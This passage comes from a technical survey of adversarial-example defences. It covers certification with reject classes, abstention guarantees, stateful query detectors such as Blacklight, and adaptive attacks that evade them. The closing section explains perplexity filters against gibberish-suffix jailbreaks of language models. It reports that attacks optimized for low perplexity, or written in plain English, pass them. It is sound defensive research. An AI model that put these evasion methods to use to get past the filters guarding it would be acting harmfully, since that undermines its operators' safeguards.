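Interval bound propagation is one way to certify a network. It starts with the range of values each pixel can take within the budget and works out a range for every activation, layer by layer. The invented cat photograph from the first section had activations h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, with logits of 2h₁ for cat and h₁ + h₂ for dog. Suppose the method gives a range of 1.4 to 2.6 for h₁ and 0.4 to 1.6 for h₂. The cat logit leads the dog logit by h₁ − h₂, which could be as low as 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.2, so the label isn't certified.

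We can now add a reject class with a logit of h₁ + 1.7. This exceeds the dog logit by 1.7 − h₂, which is at least 0.1 for every allowed change to the cat photograph, so "dog" can't win. "Truck" can't win either, since its logit is at most 0.2 and the cat logit is at least 2.8. For the unaltered photograph, the cat logit is 4 and the reject logit is 3.7, so the network still answers "cat". An ordinary dog photograph at (1, 4) has a dog logit of 5 and a reject logit of 2.7, so it isn't rejected. The system is certified on the cat photograph because every allowed change leads to "cat" or a rejection.

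*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) uses several reject classes. It illustrates the benefit with an example in which ordinary inputs lie around 0 on a line and adversarial ones around −10 and 10. A single reject class with a linear score can reject inputs on only one side, so the detector is wrong about 34% of the time. Adding a second reject class covers both sides and reduces the error to below 10%. In practice, the extra classes tended to duplicate one another, so the paper adds a training penalty for classes that contribute too little.

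On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the new network's certified figure was 42%, compared with 36% for the single reject class in the same table. Most of the gain came from a tighter proof method, as the new network reached 38.6% with interval bound propagation.

These figures also use a more generous measure than Tramèr's, because they count an ordinary image as safe even if the system rejects it. At 16/255, Baharlouei and colleagues certified 37% of images although the network labelled only 34% of clean images correctly. That would be impossible under Tramèr's definition, which requires the network to label the original image correctly. Even at 8/255, the network labelled only 43% of clean images correctly, so an operator who wants a proof has to accept far lower accuracy than adversarial training gives.

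A certified classifier can serve as a detector if it rejects every input whose label it can't certify. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, pointed out that such a detector catches every adversarial example within the certified distance but also flags some ordinary inputs. It catches them all because, if the classifier gives the altered image a different label from the original and the original is within the certified distance of the altered image, no sound method can certify that the label stays the same throughout that distance.

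### What abstention can guarantee

Tramèr's theorem assumes that the attacker makes small changes of a known kind and that the defender looks at one input at a time. Under different assumptions, the ability to abstain can help by much more than a factor of two.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) puts no limit on how an attacker can change inputs. The learner trains a classifier h on n labelled examples. An attacker who knows everything, including h, then replaces any number of n ordinary test inputs with any inputs they choose. The learner sees the whole unlabelled batch before deciding which inputs to answer.

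It needs the whole batch because an attacker who finds one misclassified input can submit it thousands of times. Each copy looks normal by itself, and only the repetition is suspicious.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for another rule that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees on many of the test inputs. It rejects every input on which the two rules disagree, then repeats the search until no such rule is left. Suppose the true rule labels numbers positive if they fall in some interval. The training data include positives from 2 to 5 and negatives at 1 and 6, and h uses the interval from 2 to 5. If an attacker submits many test inputs at 5.5, an interval from 2 to 5.7 fits the training data equally well but disagrees with h on all of those inputs, so Rejectron rejects them.

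The proof assumes that the true rule is among those the algorithm can consider. The true rule always agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on many of the accepted test inputs, the true rule would disagree with it there, and the search would not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new inputs from the same source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of test inputs it answers wrongly and the share of the original ordinary inputs it would reject are each at most

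√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a family of rules is. It is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, d = 2, because no interval can include two points and leave out one between them. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 7.6%.

The bound soon becomes useless for more flexible rules. At a VC dimension d of 1,000, reducing it to 10% takes about 4.6 million labelled examples and as many test inputs, and large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that no method can improve much on the √(d/n) rate in general. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many of the attacker's inputs the system rejects, so an attacker can still overload the fallback with rejected inputs. Palumbo and colleagues report that the method did poorly under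 strong attacks when other researchers tried it with deep networks.

Palumbo and colleagues returned to small changes but still let the defender see the test inputs first. They used Tramèr's converse to build a better defence, which rejects any input within ε/3 of the classifier's boundary. Suppose an attacker moves x by ε to z, and the path is split into three equal steps. If the classifier correctly labels everything within ε/3 of x, its label is right at the end of the first step. If its label also stays the same within ε/3 of that point, it is right at the end of the second step. The system accepts z only if the label stays the same within ε/3 of z, which includes the end of the second step, so any label it gives z must be right.

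The first two conditions are achievable only if some available classifier makes no mistakes under changes of up to 2ε/3. The comparable guarantee for seeing the test inputs without rejecting any requires a classifier that makes no mistakes under changes of up to 2ε. For the same data, adding rejection therefore triples the size of the attack that the theory can handle. With rejection alone, the number of training examples in the guarantee still grows exponentially with the VC dimension, as it does without rejection, whereas seeing the test inputs makes the growth linear.

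The learner isn't given the location of x, so it searches for a classifier that is constant around every point the path might have passed through, and it may not find one. A practical version reached 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, when the best ordinary classifier reached 66.6%. Ordinary classifiers have since passed 73.9% without access to the test inputs and without rejecting any.

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who can move an input's features any distance, but only within a randomly chosen set of directions. If the classifier cannot abstain, at least one class has almost no defence against this attacker. Every point in feature space needs a label, so some class gets no more than half of the space. If the attacker moves an input from that class far enough in a random direction,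 it ends up with another label about half the time or more.

A simple rule does much better if it can abstain. It gives an input the label of the nearest training example, but only if that example is within a distance τ. To get a wrong label, the attacker has to pass within τ of a training example from another class. If that example is 10τ from the input, a random line through the input passes within τ of it about 6% of the time in two dimensions and 0.5% in three. With hundreds of dimensions the chance is negligible, even after multiplying by the number of training examples. The classes must be well separated, though, and a small τ makes the rule reject more ordinary inputs.

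This doesn't contradict Tramèr's theorem. The classifier that Tramèr constructs searches through the changes open to the attacker, so it must be given those changes. Here the attacker has the random directions and the classifier doesn't. If the classifier had them, it could search along them for an accepted input and recover the label.

The assumption of random directions is also the model's main weakness as a description of real attacks, because gradient attacks choose their direction. Balcan and colleagues note that an attacker who can move the features any distance in any direction always wins. Gradient attacks have already steered images into the accepted regions of detectors that use nearest neighbours much as this rule does.

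## Detection when the attacker has limited access or does not adapt

Most attacks that defeat detectors use gradients computed on a copy of the system. Someone attacking an online service usually has no copy and can only send inputs and read the outputs. Other attackers have the classifier but don't know that a detector exists, and some errors occur without an attacker. A detector may be useful in these situations even if an attacker with full access could beat it.

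### Watching the sequence of queries

An attacker who can't compute gradients can estimate them by sending many slightly different versions of an image and comparing the model's outputs. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed detecting this series of queries instead of the adversarial image it produces. Their detector keeps a record of each account's recent queries. It compares each new query with the 50 most similar ones and raises an alarm if their average distance from the new query is below a threshold. The operator then closes the account.

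The detector measures distance in a feature space, where an encoder represents each image as 256 numbers. Like the encoders in Deep Latent Defence, this encoder is trained with a contrastive loss, but it learns to place altered copies of the same image close together instead of images of the same class.

The alterations include small rotations, shifts and brightness changes, so the encoder learns to place such copies close together even when their pixels differ a lot. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order.

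Two standard query attacks always succeeded eventually, but they triggered 6,377 and 288 alarms on average. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that the detector empties its record after an alarm, so it can raise at most one alarm every 51 queries. The attacks took 325,200 and 14,720 queries, which allows for about 6,376 and 289 alarms, so the detector raised practically every alarm it could.

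The attacks still succeed, so the detector protects a service by making them more expensive. The most effective attack that Chen and colleagues designed against their own detector succeeded 76% of the time and triggered 97 alarms, and the attacker would lose an account with each alarm. When the detector used pixel distance instead of the encoder, the attack triggered only 12. Chen and colleagues calculated that if the record held an account's last 10,000 queries, making one adversarial image without triggering an alarm would cost about $1,500 in query fees, compared with $20 on an unprotected service.

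The detector can't catch an attack prepared offline on a substitute model, so the paper suggests combining it with adversarial training. It also doesn't stop an attacker who will accept any misclassified image, because the classifier was only 92% accurate and already mislabelled about one ordinary image in 13.

### Blacklight

Attackers can often open many accounts cheaply. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that attackers who kept sending queries after each alarm succeeded against the 2019 detector 78–100% of the time, because it flagged fewer than 2% of their queries. Their Blacklight detector instead keeps one record for all accounts and rejects every query it flags.

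Comparing whole images would be too slow. It took 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million others. Blacklight therefore reduces each image to a short fingerprint. For CIFAR-10, it works as follows:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, in steps of 50 on the 0–255 scale, which removes most small changes.
2. Slide a window of 20 values along the image's 3,072 numbers, one place at a time, to get 3,053 overlapping strips.
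3. Combine each strip with a secret random value, called a salt, and apply a one-way hash function, which turns the strip into a random-looking number.
4. Keep the 50 hashes that come first in numerical order.

Blacklight flags an image if more than 25 of the 50 hashes in its fingerprint match those of any single earlier image. Each value in an image appears in at most 20 of the 3,053 strips, so if two queries differ in one value, by enough to survive the rounding, on average only about 0.3 of the 50 hashes change. Unrelated photographs share very few hashes.

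Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five query attacks on four image collections. It detected every attack, usually within seven queries, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. When the system rejected the queries that Blacklight flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The operator empties the record and changes the salt every day, and Li and colleagues estimated that an attacker who waited for these resets would need about three years.

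They also tested attackers who knew about Blacklight, including some who knew every setting except the salt. Blacklight remained effective in most of these tests, but when they quadrupled the perturbation budget, it detected only 40% of two kinds of attack.

### Query attacks that adapt

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, adapted six query attacks to stateful defences. On CIFAR-10, the standard attacks never succeeded against Blacklight, while the adapted ones succeeded on 81–99% of images. Their success rates varied more on ImageNet, from 38% to 100%. On every dataset, at least one attack succeeded against each of the four defences tested at least 99% of the time.

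The defences added little to the attacker's costs. One attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 1,500 queries against Blacklight and about 900 against an unprotected model, a difference of less than $1 at typical prices. The largest extra cost was about $18, for an attack on ImageNet that used only the model's output labels and had to make the model output a chosen label.

Ordinary query attacks evaded the 2019 detector when spread over between 2 and 21 accounts on average. So few accounts were enough mostly because newer attacks use far fewer queries. The attack with the fewest queries took 67, and the detector can't raise an alarm before an account's 51st query. Some of these attacks were easier than those in the original tests, because they used the classifier's probabilities or counted any wrong label as a success, but even the hardest case needed far fewer accounts than the original estimate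 of about 100.

Each time a stateful defence rejects a query, the attacker learns something about which queries it considers similar, and this weakness is hard to remove. Feng and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not know which defence was running, or whether there was one. Making Blacklight's similarity test stricter raised its false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. When Blacklight was combined with another fingerprint detector, attacks succeeded 63–95% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on detection for a general class of these defences, which show how detection trades off against false positives.

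### Newer stateful detectors

Later designs use more information than the similarity between two queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links related queries into a graph and uses a graph neural network to predict whether they belong to an attack. It reports more robust detection than Blacklight, including against adaptive attacks. Blacklight also detected none of the runs of a new image attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026).

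Blacklight's low false-positive rate also depends on users sending unrelated pictures. Successive frames from a fixed camera can look enough alike for it to mistake them for an attack. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested it on 100 sequences of camera stills for each of two classifiers. It wrongly flagged all 100 for one classifier and 96 for the other. When tuned to flag none of these sequences, it detected only 53 and 41 of 100 attacks, respectively.

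Their own detector also checks the classifier's confidence. An attacker uses each answer to choose the next query, so confidence in the original label tends to drift, perhaps from 0.95 to 0.91, 0.88 and 0.82. They expected confidence on camera stills to vary without a pattern. The detector collects at least 15 similar queries and applies the Ljung–Box test, which measures how well earlier values in a series predict later ones. It flags the sequence if a pattern that strong would arise by chance less than 2.5% of the time.

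For both classifiers, the detector caught all 100 attacks and flagged none of 300 harmless sequences. The second check may do worse on other video, because the classifier's confidence may drift without an attack, for example when a car drives steadily towards the camera.

There is little evidence that the defense works against informed attackers. Lee and colleagues ran two of the adapted attacks from 2023 on 20 images per dataset, against the similarity check alone, and no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. But in the same test, neither attack beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded on 82% and 98% of images. This suggests that the attacks in the 2026 test were probably weaker than they should have been.

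### Secrecy and randomness

Stateful detectors rely partly on secrecy. Chen and colleagues kept their encoder private, so an attacker can learn about it only by seeing when accounts get closed. They calculated that each closed account reveals about 5.6 bits, and expected that an attacker would need thousands of accounts to learn enough about the encoder to fool it.

An attacker can get past a detector without reconstructing it. The adapted attacks of 2023 beat Blacklight without learning its salt. Hiding the parameters helps even less for detectors that judge single images, because attacks that work on a substitute often work on the original too.

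Designers can also make a detector behave unpredictably. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, added randomness to spam and intrusion detectors both in training and in use, and found that it made them harder to evade. The difficulty is that an attacker may get more than one try. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, put this as a simple formula. If a randomised system handles a given input correctly with probability p, and each attempt is independent, it handles N attempts correctly with probability

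p^N

If a randomized system withstands each attempt independently with probability p = 0.95, the chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A system that fixes its random choices in advance has the same average accuracy on a single attempt, but it gives the same answer each time an input is repeated, so repeating an attempt doesn't help the attacker.

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness made three randomised classifiers robust. Fixing the random choices made little difference to two of them. The third adds noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model, which is meant to remove the attack too. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise each time, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns, it matched its accuracy with fresh noise. Most of the protection therefore came from the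 cleaning step, although some variation in the noise helped.

Blacklight avoids the problem of repeated attempts because its salt stays the same all day and its record of queries would catch an image sent twice. A randomised detector could address the same problem by keeping a query record.

Hiding or changing parameters forces attackers to use more queries, accounts or distortion, but how much more depends on the best attack known at the time. For the 2019 detector, the number of accounts needed fell from about 100 to as few as two within four years.

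### Attackers who don't know about the detector

A detector is most likely to work against an attacker who ignores it. Many of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied failed even against such attackers, but some newer ones, such as BEYOND, catch most standard attacks. These detectors are useful to an operator who mainly expects attacks made with public tools, provided that attacks are common enough for the alarms to be worth checking. Their protection can drop sharply when an attacker takes the detector into account, as happened with BEYOND.

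An attacker may also soon learn of the detector, because a visible rejection strongly suggests that something is screening the inputs. An operator could instead log suspicious inputs silently and review them later. This reveals less, but the system still answers the attacker until the review takes place.

### Errors without an opponent

Particle physicists train classifiers on simulated collisions and use them on real ones, after checking that the simulated and real data agree. *Shapes are not enough* tests how wrong a classifier could be on data that pass those checks. Its attack, CONSERVAttack, alters simulated events so that the classifier classifies them differently, while keeping the distribution of each measured quantity and the correlations between quantities almost unchanged.

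The physicists say that malicious inputs are of very little or no concern in their field. They use the attack to estimate the largest error that an unnoticed flaw in the simulation could cause.

The main test used a public dataset for finding Higgs bosons, with 30 measured quantities per event. The researchers trained ten classifiers of the same design from different random starting points and altered events to fool each one. The altered events changed a classifier's answer about 70% of the time across all ten. The researchers then trained a separate detector for each classifier on clean events and events altered to fool that classifier, and tested it on events altered to fool the others.

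Removing the events that the detectors caught reduced the fooling rate to about 5–8%, so the detectors had caught roughly nine in ten of the events that would have fooled the classifier. Adversarial training reduced the rate only to 15–20%.

CONSERVAttack did not try to evade the detectors. This is realistic here because a flaw in a simulation doesn't adapt to a detector, though it would be a serious gap in a security test. The bigger uncertainty is whether real flaws resemble the changes CONSERVAttack makes. The same algorithm produced the training and test events, so the 5–8% may not apply to other kinds of flaws.

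Some false alarms were also systematic. In a second task, distinguishing particle jets from two sources, the physicists counted the clean events that two, three or four of their ten detectors flagged, and each count was significantly higher than chance predicts. For comparison, if ten detectors each wrongly flagged a random 5% of 100,000 clean events, exactly four of them would agree on about 96 events. Some ordinary events evidently look adversarial to detectors trained this way, so retraining a detector from a new starting point won't remove all of its false alarms.

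### Perplexity filters for text

Some attacks on language models add a string of apparent gibberish to a request so that the model ignores its safeguards. A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds hard to predict. The model reads the text in short pieces, called tokens, and gives each token a probability based on those before it. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026), which uses perplexity to find traces of attacks in computer logs, defines it as the exponential of the average cross-entropy. For a text of T tokens with probabilities q₁ to q_T, this is

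perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log qₜ)

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5, the perplexity is 2.5. If each has a probability of 0.001, it is 1,000.

The filter blocks a prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) sets the threshold just high enough to let through every unaltered prompt in its data, but new unaltered prompts can still exceed it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may cause many false positives. The filter can add almost no computation, because the model already computes the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

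A long ordinary passage can hide a short strange one from a filter that measures perplexity over the whole prompt. If 80 tokens have a perplexity of 10 and another 20 have a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 40. A windowed filter computes perplexity separately for each stretch of text, so it would detect the 20 strange tokens.

Detection of adversarial text has not been reliable against informed attackers. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), attacks that were also optimized for low perplexity could almost always pass the plain perplexity filter. Only 20% passed the windowed filter, but the paper still calls perplexity filtering alone "heavy-handed". According to *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025), later work defeated perplexity-threshold detection. In the Gemini paper, the perplexity filter is expected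 to work only on prompts that people can't read. A harmful instruction in plain English has ordinary perplexity.

Stateful detection has a similar weakness on text. Feng and colleagues confirmed that Blacklight cut the success rate of a word-substitution attack on a text classifier from 100% to 0%. A preliminary attack adapted to Blacklight succeeded 78% of the time, but it changed 20% of the words on average, which a reader might well notice.
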